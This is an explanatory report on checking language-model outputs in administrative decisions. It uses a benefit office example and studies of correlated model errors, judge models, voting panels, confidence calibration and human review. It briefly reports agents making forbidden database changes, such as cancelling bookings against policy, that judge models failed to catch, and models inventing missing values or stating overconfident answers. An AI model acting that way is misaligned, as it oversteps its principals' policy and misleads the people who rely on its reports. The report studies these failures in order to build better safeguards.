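Even so, the guards raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids. The share of tasks the agent completed on all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%.

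These results come from older models, and newer ones may write better guards. An expert would still need to review the code, since a faulty guard repeats the same error in every case it covers, as MiDAS did in Michigan. But the expert can read the guard, test it and correct it once for all later cases, which is an advantage over an instruction in a prompt.

### Where do the facts come from?

The main objection to all these checks is that a deterministic rule is only as reliable as the facts it receives. If a model supplies those facts, the rule may apply the policy correctly to a misreading.

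*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this can happen unnoticed. Many agent programs treat whatever a software tool returns as an observation. This makes sense if the tool queries a database, but a developer can also build a tool called `risk_expert` that returns another language model's judgment. The agent then receives that judgment in the same form as a database result.

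Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*, because a model's judgement gains the status of a fact just by passing through a tool.

In the benefit office, a gate might allow a record of `refused` only if a tool, `check_notice`, confirms that the notice came in time. The tool could consult the mail log, which would give the gate evidence from outside the letter. But if it instead has a second model read the same letter, both models may misread it. The office's records would then show the delivery as "confirmed", and an auditor might not realise that the tool never checked the mail log.

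As a remedy, Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling every tool as one of three types:

- An *observer* reports the state of the world, for example by querying a database or reading a sensor.
- A *computation* derives a result from observations by a fixed procedure, such as sorting or arithmetic.
- A *generator* produces statements that may or may not be true. Language models belong to this type.

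The system may treat results from observers and computations as observations, but not results from generators. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a better model does not solve the problem, because it is still a generator.

The paper contains no measurements. Its central theorem, that circular justification is inevitable in a system that treats the outputs of models and tools alike, comes close to assuming its conclusion. The paper also seems too strict about generators. If a model reads 99% of letters correctly, its answer is good evidence about a letter, even though it is not an observation.

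The practical warning is still sound, and labelling the tools may not be enough. A database query would count as an observer, but if a model wrote a wrong value to the database last month, the query would return that old misreading. The office would therefore need to store the source of each value with it.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that act on behalf of patients, includes a check of this kind. The software reports an error if the agent fills in a form field without first consulting the field's declared source, or if the value conflicts with that source.

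People who build gates largely accept the objection but reply that it applies only to some facts. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can decide from the database and the proposed action, and exclude policies that need interpretation or human judgement. Within that limit, the gate does not depend on the agent's beliefs, so it could stop the cancellation when the customer lied.

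In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) choose how to check each claim according to its type. Their system helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. Code compares dates, identifiers and numbers in a draft with the source material, and a second program estimates how similar in meaning each free-text statement is to the source.

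The system detected over 83% of invented details such as dates and identifiers, and 72% of invented statements. So it may have missed up to one in six of the invented details, even though an exact comparison was possible for them.

The reply is convincing for facts that an organisation records independently of the model, such as a booking time or a membership, but not for a condition that appears only in a letter. When the claimant writes that she was in hospital, the office has no database to check a record of `refused` against, so errors like this one would remain among the 49.

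## Does a second program or model catch the error?

No database contradicts the false record of the claimant who was in hospital. The benefit office could have a second model read her letter, then compare the two models' answers. If they differ, at least one model is wrong, and a clerk can look at the letter. If both models record a refusal, the office gets no warning, and the false record may look more reliable.

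In engineering, a *common-mode error* is one that several checks share because they rest on the same premise. How much a second check helps depends largely on how often it makes the same mistake as the first.

### How often are two readers wrong together?

Suppose the office must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant had good cause, and two models each get it wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

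But a letter that misleads one model may well mislead another. The *correlation* between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, define it for AI validators as the covariance of their failures divided by the square root of the product of the variances. If both models have the error rate p, the covariance is P(both wrong) − p² and each variance is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

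P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong in about 2.6% of cases, ten times as many as with independent errors. For 10,000 letters, the results are:

| Correlation | Both right | Models disagree | Both wrong | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,025 | 950 | 25 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 9,262 | 475 | 263 | 2.8% |
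| 1 | 9,500 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |

When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the comparison exposes 95% of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it exposes just under half.

The models also disagree less often as the correlation rises. An office that treated agreement as a sign of quality would therefore be most confident in the most correlated pair, which gives it the least protection.

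### Seven matching counts

Rovai (2026) describes a common-mode error from start to finish in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*. Rovai built software that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). The software produced seven counts of discrepancies, such as the number of objects listed as still in orbit in one catalogue and as gone in the other.

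The software calculated every count twice. A Python program worked from the catalogue files. Queries in SPARQL, a language for searching linked facts, worked from a graph of 2.3 million facts that another program had built from those files. If any pair of counts had differed, the software would have stopped with an error. All seven pairs matched, and Rovai published the results, but three of the counts were wrong:

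| What the software counted | Both calculations | Later reference count |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on which the catalogues disagree about whether they are in orbit | 932 | 220 |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 |
| Objects whose loss of tracking CelesTrak does not disclose | 1,104 | 1,094 |

The largest error came from GCAT's status codes. Each GCAT record covers one phase of an object's flight, and the code names the event that ended the phase. Rovai had inferred what the codes meant from the data instead of reading GCAT's definitions. In simplified form, the resulting rule was:

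```python
GONE = {"R", "D", "L", "F"}      # the real list is longer

def still_in_orbit(status):
    return status not in GONE
```

The list omitted the code for docking, so the rule treated every docked object as still in orbit. GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends at its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both catalogues are right, but the software counted this as a disagreement. Docking and attachment accounted for 500 of the 932 disagreements.

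The benefit office made a similar mistake when its software treated the unfamiliar absence code `M7` as a refusal. If Rovai's rule had left unlisted codes unclassified, it would have produced 208 disagreements, all of which a later check confirmed.

The Python program and the program that built the graph imported the same list of codes from a shared file, so the SPARQL queries counted facts that already contained the misreading. The two calculations used different languages and data structures, but the meaning they gave a code could not have differed for any object in the catalogues.

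The other two errors had different causes. The software had never downloaded one of GCAT's files, and Rovai had overlooked a field in CelesTrak's data.

A third program tested the graph against a set of rules and reported 3,564 problems, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. It selected the same items from the same graph, so its total would have matched however wrong the counts were.

### The correction was wrong too

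After reading GCAT's definitions, Rovai corrected the rule, and the number of disagreements fell from 932 to 261. The new rule treated every object that had exploded or collided as destroyed, although an object can survive a collision. GCAT lists the later phases of such objects in a separate file, which the software had never read. That file shows, for example, that the satellites Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33 were still in orbit after they collided in 2009. Including the later phases removed 42 disagreements and added one, leaving 220.

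Rovai had meanwhile written three new checks. All of them exposed the original error, but none flagged the new one:

- One check required every status code to belong to a named category. Explosions and collisions now had a category, so it passed, even though the category was wrong.
- Another compared the files that GCAT publishes with those the software had loaded. Rovai had limited it to the main catalogues, so it did not cover the file of later phases.
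- A third grouped the disagreements by type. It showed 44 exploded or collided objects that CelesTrak listed as in orbit, but Rovai took them as confirmation that the catalogues disagreed.

A line-by-line reading of GCAT's definitions finally exposed the mistake. Even 220 is not certain, since another of GCAT's files gives 219.

### Asking a model for an independent program

Rovai then tested whether a language model would write a better second calculation. Rovai gave the faulty code to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked each to write a second program to calculate the same count. Some requests asked for an "independent" program or forbade reusing code from the original. Others also included GCAT's definitions of the codes.

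The new program returned 932 in 72 of 75 trials. Of the 30 programs that models wrote when given the definitions, 29 returned 932. One Opus program included a correct comment that an object may survive a collision, but it grouped the codes in a way that reproduced the original comparison.

The three exceptions were not much better. One program misread the file and returned 0, and two stopped without giving a count. Only one of these would have revealed the problem, because it listed the unclassified codes behind the error, including docking.

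Many of the programs would have looked independent to a reviewer because they had new names and comments that cited the documentation. The definitions alone were not enough to prevent the error, perhaps because each model also had a working program to imitate. Rovai did not test what the models would have written without the faulty code.

The evidence is narrow. It comes from one pipeline, one author who built that pipeline and stood to benefit from the result, and three models from one company, with five trials for each kind of request. The models could not look anything up, and none received the file of later phases. The case shows in detail how two calculations can agree on a misreading, but not how often this happens.

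### Programs by separate authors

Software engineers have studied the same problem since the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority result. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to programmers interpreting an ambiguous specification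 in the same way.

Rovai points out that the satellite software had even less protection. Programmers who share a specification can still interpret it differently, but the satellite's two programs imported the same list of codes, so they could not differ in how they interpreted it.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

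The most common mistake was geometric. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than necessary. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Voting did not correct the mistakes that programs shared. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so they probably failed on nearly the same inputs.

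### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

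These models are now old, but newer work has found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These percentages cannot be used as ρ in the formula because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the percentage would always be 100%.

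In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied a task much closer to reading a condition. They had 28 models approve or reject items in four tests, for example by judging whether evidence supports a claim or whether a program is correct.

Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff, and estimate the correlation between the scores. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between models from different families. When the same model answered repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking it again provided almost no protection.

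The correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between errors. In Li and Hai's statistical model, if two readers are each wrong in 5% of cases and their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in about 1.6% of cases, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.27 in the earlier formula. The second reader would expose roughly 69% of the first reader's errors, which is useful but well below the 95% it would expose if their errors were independent.

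This figure may not apply to the benefit office's own letters, because the correlation varied widely between pairs of models, and Li and Hai could not estimate it for models that approved or rejected almost everything.

### Can a model judge whether a record is true?

A second model can act as a *judge* that compares the first model's record with the letter, instead of reading the letter from scratch. A judge can still share the first model's misreading. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

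**Mathematical translations.** *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) checks translations of mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean's compiler checks the form of a translation, but if a model leaves out one of the problem's conditions, the result may still compile. *SAGE* therefore adds a language model as a judge, which scores the translation on seven scales and passes it only if it meets the threshold on all seven.

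The gate matched the majority of three human annotators on 71.1% of 45 translations. The researchers had chosen these to be difficult, and 25 of them compiled despite a subtle mathematical flaw. On two larger public sets, the gate was right 85.7% and 88.8% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.4% and 69.6%, so the gate added information. But 12% and 18% of the translations it passed were still unfaithful.

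The gate's verdicts became less informative when the system used them to revise its translations. With feedback from the compiler alone, 74.7% of translations compiled and passed the gate, and 75.0% compiled and passed review by an outside judge from another model family. When the system also used the gate's feedback, the first figure rose to 93.7%, but the second rose only to 77.3%.

The improvement was 19 percentage points by the gate's measure but about two by the outside judge's. The same model wrote the translations and scored them for the gate, which may have made shared mistakes more likely. The outside judge also makes errors and requires four unanimous verdicts, so neither the gate nor the judge gives the true success rate.

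In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on tau2-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. The judge read the transcripts of 2,160 conversations and decided whether the agent had handled each one correctly. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. The benchmark does its own scoring by comparing the final database with an answer key. The judge agreed with that scoring only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

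Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. They found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should have left it alone, for example by cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. They also found 55 conversations that were correct in every respect. Im gave these conversations to several judges, with and without the company's policy:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
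|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught all 11 forbidden changes when it had the policy, but it also rejected most of the correct conversations. The model that reviewed argument graphs had a milder version of this problem. If a benefit office used such a strict judge, its clerks would have to recheck a lot of correct work.

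The simple rule did best in the table, but it had the advantage of an answer key. It compared whether the agent changed the database with whether the key called for a change. A real office would have to specify in advance when each type of request calls for a change. The rule also missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 11 forbidden changes and two annotators, both from the same organisation and one of them Im.

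A judge model also needs to see the relevant evidence. Im tested one that reviewed proposed changes using a shortened version of the conversation. In one case, the order's status began at character 950 of a database result, but the judge received only the first 800 characters. It rejected a valid change five times because it could not confirm the status.

### Voting among different models

The benefit of adding more models to a panel soon levels off. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N voters with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent votes. Eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts at that correlation would be equivalent to more than 3.3. Giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy did not fix this.

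Small models' errors can be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

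Voting is more likely to help when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. This could help with a date or an amount, where models may make different mistakes. On a yes-or-no condition, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so the right answer needs more than half the votes to win.

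Voting can still remove much of the error. In Li and Hai's model, if each panel member is wrong in 5% of cases and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, enlarging the panel could lower the majority vote's error rate to 1.7%, about a third of the original rate, but no lower.

The benefit office could require all its models, rather than a majority, to agree on `refused` before it stops a payment, because wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than a short delay. When Li and Hai set the number of votes required according to how serious each kind of error is, the average loss fell by 13% compared with majority voting. When they also accounted for the correlations, the reduction was 16%. Requiring unanimity would leave the office with more real refusals to resolve by other means.

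He and Yu report a much larger benefit from a panel that reviews changes to cloud computing systems. In their test, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel's members used models from different families and had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some could veto a change. The review typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds.

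This is the best result for a panel among these tests, but He and Yu designed both the system and the scenarios. They also excluded ambiguous cases from the safety results, and models may be most likely to share a mistake in those cases. Each validator can consult different system data, so the improvement may not come from voting alone.

### What would make a second check independent?

A separately written program can catch coding mistakes. In the earlier example, a programmer looked for `not-notified` instead of `not_notified`. A second program by someone else would probably have handled the value correctly, and comparing the two would have revealed the bug. But to catch a misread condition, the second check needs a different source of information about what the condition means or whether it is true.

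To catch errors in meaning, Rovai recommends listing every definition the two calculations share and checking each against the original source. In the benefit office, the shared definition could be part of a prompt that tells both models to record `refused` if "the notice arrived in time and the claimant did not come". Both would follow this instruction correctly and record the hospital patient as having refused. Comparing the prompt with the benefit rules would expose the mistake, but replacing one of the models with another company's would not.

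The office could check the facts by asking the claimant for a hospital certificate. The certificate could also be wrong, but a model's misreading of the letter would not cause that error, so the two errors are much less likely to occur together.

Two documents can share one source. If the office's software copies the appointment date from its calendar onto the notice, the two will match even when a clerk has entered the wrong day. The claimant may then come on the day she agreed to by telephone, while both documents show that she missed her appointment.

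## What do an "unknown" answer and human review add?

When two models share a mistake, comparing their answers does not reveal it. The benefit office can also let the model answer "unknown" for a condition, and it can have a clerk decide the cases most likely to be wrong.

Suppose a claimant writes only, "I couldn't come on Tuesday." If the allowed reasons were `refused`, `good_cause` and `not_notified`, the model would have to pick one, and the record would contain a reason that the letter does not support. A yes-or-no field called `had_good_cause` would have the same problem. The value `false` could mean that the claimant had no good cause or that nobody knows, and the software would stop the payment either way.

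The office's schema avoids this by allowing `unknown`, but the value helps only if the software handles it sensibly. The software could keep paying the claimant and pass the case to a clerk, who would telephone them. If it suspended the payment until a clerk had time, `unknown` would do much the same harm as `refused`.

The model also has to use the "unknown" answer when it applies. Lee's small models often picked a software tool when the right answer was `None`. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes a similar tendency in GPT-4o when it extracted data from invoices. When the prompt asked for a particular field that the invoice did not contain, the model tended to invent a plausible value. When the prompt asked what the invoice contained, the values the model reported were more reliable, but it tended to miss inconspicuous ones.

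### One question per condition

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) breaks a decision into short questions about its conditions, each with written criteria for answering yes, no or unknown. A model answers one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question or the final decision.

The main test uses 8,276 cases from ShARC, a collection of written rules with questions from users. The right decision is yes, no, irrelevant or "more information needed". In one case, the rule requires people who are new to tax credits to order a claim form. The user asks whether they need the form but mentions only where they live. The model returned `unknown` both when asked whether the user's description confirmed a required condition and when asked whether it ruled one out. The result was "more information needed", which left open whether the user was new to tax credits.

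The method used an average of 2.99 questions per case and was right 67.70% of the time. The same model, a hosted system called JEV, was right 68.23% of the time when it gave the decision directly. Splitting the decision into questions did not improve accuracy, but it lets a reviewer see which answer led to a wrong decision. The comparison does not show how much `unknown` contributes, because the direct decision also allowed "more information needed".

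Models differ greatly in how often they use the value. These are two models' answers to one question about the same 5,243 cases:

| Model | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier local model | 199 | 5,044 | 0 |
| JEV | 2,156 | 1,843 | 1,244 |

Both models gave only allowed answers, and the counts do not show which was right more often. An office that switched from JEV to the local model would stop getting `unknown` answers to this question and would see no error message. Switching from the local model to JEV would send 24% of the cases to the office's clerks.

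Gao and colleagues also tested JEV on 65 Chinese shopping listings. The policy forbids claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns children's development. When a single question covered the whole policy clause, JEV flagged 42 listings, 24 of them wrongly. Asking about the exemption separately reduced the false positives to 5, but it also reduced the real violations found from 18 to 15.

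One of the three missed violations was an advertisement for seaweed calcium that did not mention children. JEV still answered yes to the exemption question, with a probability of 0.51. In the demonstration, a reviewer changed this answer to no, and the software reran the rule and found the violation. The reviewer could see the correct label for the listing, which a clerk in a real office could not. But the software could have used the low probability to send the case to a person.

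### Confidence thresholds

With a *confidence threshold*, the software sends a record to a clerk if the model's confidence is below a chosen level. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 records, of which 50 are wrong. Clerks review the 150 least confident records and find and correct 30 errors. The software accepts the other 850, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted records is 2.4% instead of 5%.

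If the clerks had picked 150 records at random, they would have found only seven or eight errors. The confidence scores are therefore useful, but the 20 remaining errors all had high scores. The office would not know there were 20 without auditing some of the accepted records.

The confidence score can be the probability the model gives its chosen value, or a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Constrained decoding can inflate the probability, as when it raised `refused` from 0.30 to 0.50 in the earlier example. With a threshold of 0.40, the software would send this record to a clerk only if it used the original probability.

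### Are the scores reliable?

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To choose which 150 letters to review, the office needs only a ranking by confidence that places wrong records mostly below correct ones. A common measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

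A model can rank its answers fairly well and still be badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. The estimates still helped to identify the more promising problems (AUC 0.714). The gap is probably much smaller in an office, because letters are far easier than research mathematics and the model in the study had picked problems it expected to solve.

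Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on a task closer to office work, answering 41 questions about financial documents. The models had to return an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol typically reported a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. When it received only the relevant documents, all 123 of its answers had a confidence of at least 90, although 17% were wrong. A rule that sent answers scored below 90 to a person would therefore have caught none of these errors.

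Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated. But when the models had to search the full set of documents, 72% of all wrong answers across the six models had a confidence of at least 80. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers. Revised scoring lowers the share to about half, but a threshold of 80 would still miss many errors.

In *ConfidenceBench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average. The best models scored 0.103, but five did worse than guessing. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour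 a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day, so the test is unusually hard on overconfident models.

A model's stated confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but it is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. An organisation that can inspect its model's internal calculations may therefore be able to get better confidence scores.

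An organisation can also combine several signals. Kumar tested this on 267 invoice fields, where the model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.705 and its stated confidence had one of 0.692. A classifier that also used scan quality and the agreement between two differently prompted readings reached 0.928. In the classifier's highest confidence band, 99.1% of values were correct, compared with about 73% overall. The test set is small and Kumar works for a company that sells document software, but the result suggests that much of the useful evidence comes from outside the model.

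In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) score each field separately so that a reviewer knows where to look. They work for Cleanlab, which developed the method. They suggest that teams could check 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest, but this seems optimistic given their own test on personal data, where GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records entirely right. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewing 5% of the records would miss most of the faulty ones.

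### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a list of plausible values that includes the true one with a chosen probability. The benefit office could use it like this, again with invented numbers:

1. Clerks establish the true reason in 99 past letters.
2. For each letter, the software looks up the probability that the model gave to the true reason. It sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest.
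3. To include the true reason 90% of the time, it takes the 90th probability in the order, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose this is 0.25.
4. For each new letter, it lists every reason with a probability of at least 0.25.

In the earlier example, the model gave `refused` a probability of 0.50 and `not_notified` 0.33 under the constraint. Both would be on the list, so the software would send the letter to a clerk. It could process letters automatically when the list contains only one reason.

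The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces longer lists. It requires the new letter and the 99 past ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. If a postal strike causes many late notices, the letters are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The 90% is also an average over all letters. If half of the lists contain a single reason, as many as 20% of those reasons could be wrong without violating the guarantee, as long as all the longer lists contain the true one. The office would therefore have to check separately how often its automatic decisions are right.

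### What does a quotation prove?

The office could also require the model to quote the sentence that supports its value. A short program can then check that the quotation occurs in the letter:

```python
def quotation_occurs(quotation, letter):
    return quotation != "" and quotation in letter
```

Without the first condition, the program would accept an empty quotation, because Python treats an empty string as part of every text.

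If the model invents a quotation, the check fails and the software can send the case to a clerk. But a successful check proves only that the words occur in the letter. For the claimant who was in hospital, the model could record `refused` and quote "I was in hospital that day." The software would accept the quotation because it is genuine, even though it supports a different value. A genuine quotation can also leave out words that matter, such as "My mother" before "had breast cancer".

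Sánchez makes the same point about citations, which don't prove that a statement follows from the cited text. Kumar uses 40 signals, only one of which is whether the value occurs in the document. Gao and colleagues require a quotation when a reviewer corrects an answer, and their software checks that the quotation occurs in the case before using the correction to train the model.

Sometimes the model has no sentence to quote for a condition. If a customer orders noodles and doesn't mention allergies, no part of the order supports setting `peanut_allergy` to `false`. A strict quotation rule would make the model record `unknown`, and the restaurant would have to ask the customer.

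A quotation may help mainly by letting a clerk spot a mismatch quickly, but only if the software sends her the case.

### Automation bias

Clerks can still approve a wrong value because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

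Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers review figures on companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures from tables, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented figure, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
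| Figure that does not meet the written rules | 31% |

A misread condition is often like the last kind of error, because the reviewer has to understand the rule to notice it. A program that checked whether each figure appeared in the table would probably have caught many of the digit errors, but it would have missed a figure from the wrong year, because that figure is also in the table. The workers were therefore best at finding the errors that software could find most easily.

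The experiment used only ten tables, so the percentages depend heavily on the particular examples. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, whereas clerks who see an error only occasionally may be less alert.

Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

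Experts can make the same mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which medical experts judged, with AI advice, whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, but in 38 (7% of all assessments) they gave up a correct judgement. Time pressure did not change how often they did so, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

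Adding an explanation is not a reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

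According to the same review, people rely less on an AI if they decide before seeing its answer. The benefit office could easily have clerks do this with short letters. The clerk would read the letter and choose a reason, and the software would then show whether the model had chosen a different one. But with a 200-page case file, the clerk would have to repeat almost all of the model's work.

### A review package for experts

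In *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow*, Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev (2026) propose giving reviewers more than the finished record. Their system translates descriptions of oil-drilling signals into formal statements. When a user asked for the "Bottom Hole Depth" signal, the model wrote plausible statements but left out the depth's reference frame. A syntax and type check could have accepted these statements, because the user had not mentioned a reference frame either.

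In their proposal, a language model prepares a package that shows the context it used, the choices it made, possible alternatives, statements that seem to be missing, and any concept the system may have no term for. An expert then decides whether the result is adequate. If the original request is too vague, the system should ask a specific question or offer several interpretations instead of guessing.

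For the claimant in hospital, an invented package could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The full letter, with "I was in hospital that day" highlighted |
| Recorded value | `refused` |
| Alternative | `good_cause` |
| Missing information | The dates of the hospital stay |
| Possible gap in the rules | No instruction on whether a claimant must send a certificate |

Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether such packages improve decisions. A package could strengthen automation bias, because the model that misread the letter may leave out the right alternative. The office could reduce this risk by showing the clerk the package only after she has read the letter and chosen a reason.

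Reviewers can also find that a question is unclear. In a test on bank customers' queries, Gao and colleagues reviewed 122 disputed answers, confirmed 83 as the model's mistakes, and reworded 14 ambiguous questions. After they retrained the model on the corrections, accuracy rose from 84.83% to 86.16%.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that a record is wrong, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, H the harm of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. If reviewers do not spoil correct records, a review is worthwhile when:

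p × d × H > c

Suppose a review costs £8, wrongly stopping a payment does £400 of harm, and wrongly continuing one does £40 of harm. If clerks catch every error, the two kinds of record should have different confidence thresholds. Clerks should review a record of `refused`, which stops the payment, when the chance of an error is above 2%, and a record that continues the payment only when that chance is above 20%.

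In the earlier example, the office accepted 850 confident records, of which 20 were wrong. Suppose that 100 of them say `refused` and 12 of these are wrong, while the other 750 include 8 payments that should have stopped:

| Records reviewed | Cost of review | Harm avoided if clerks catch all errors | Harm avoided if clerks catch 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refusals | £800 | £4,800 | £1,488 |
| 750 others | £6,000 | £320 | £99 |

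The office should review all the refusals, even if its clerks do no better than Beck's workers did on the hardest errors. Reviewing the other records would cost far more than it saved. These amounts are crude, since £400 may not reflect what happens to someone who can't pay the rent, but a higher figure would strengthen the case for reviewing refusals.

The office should put this requirement in its software instead of relying on the model to decide when a person is needed. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested two small models on 166 profiles of new employees, 43 of which required human approval. Qwen2.5 identified the higher risk but sent none of the 43 to a person. Llama 3.1 sent all 43, along with others that did not need approval. When the researchers added a fixed rule setting the minimum level of review, both systems sent all 43.

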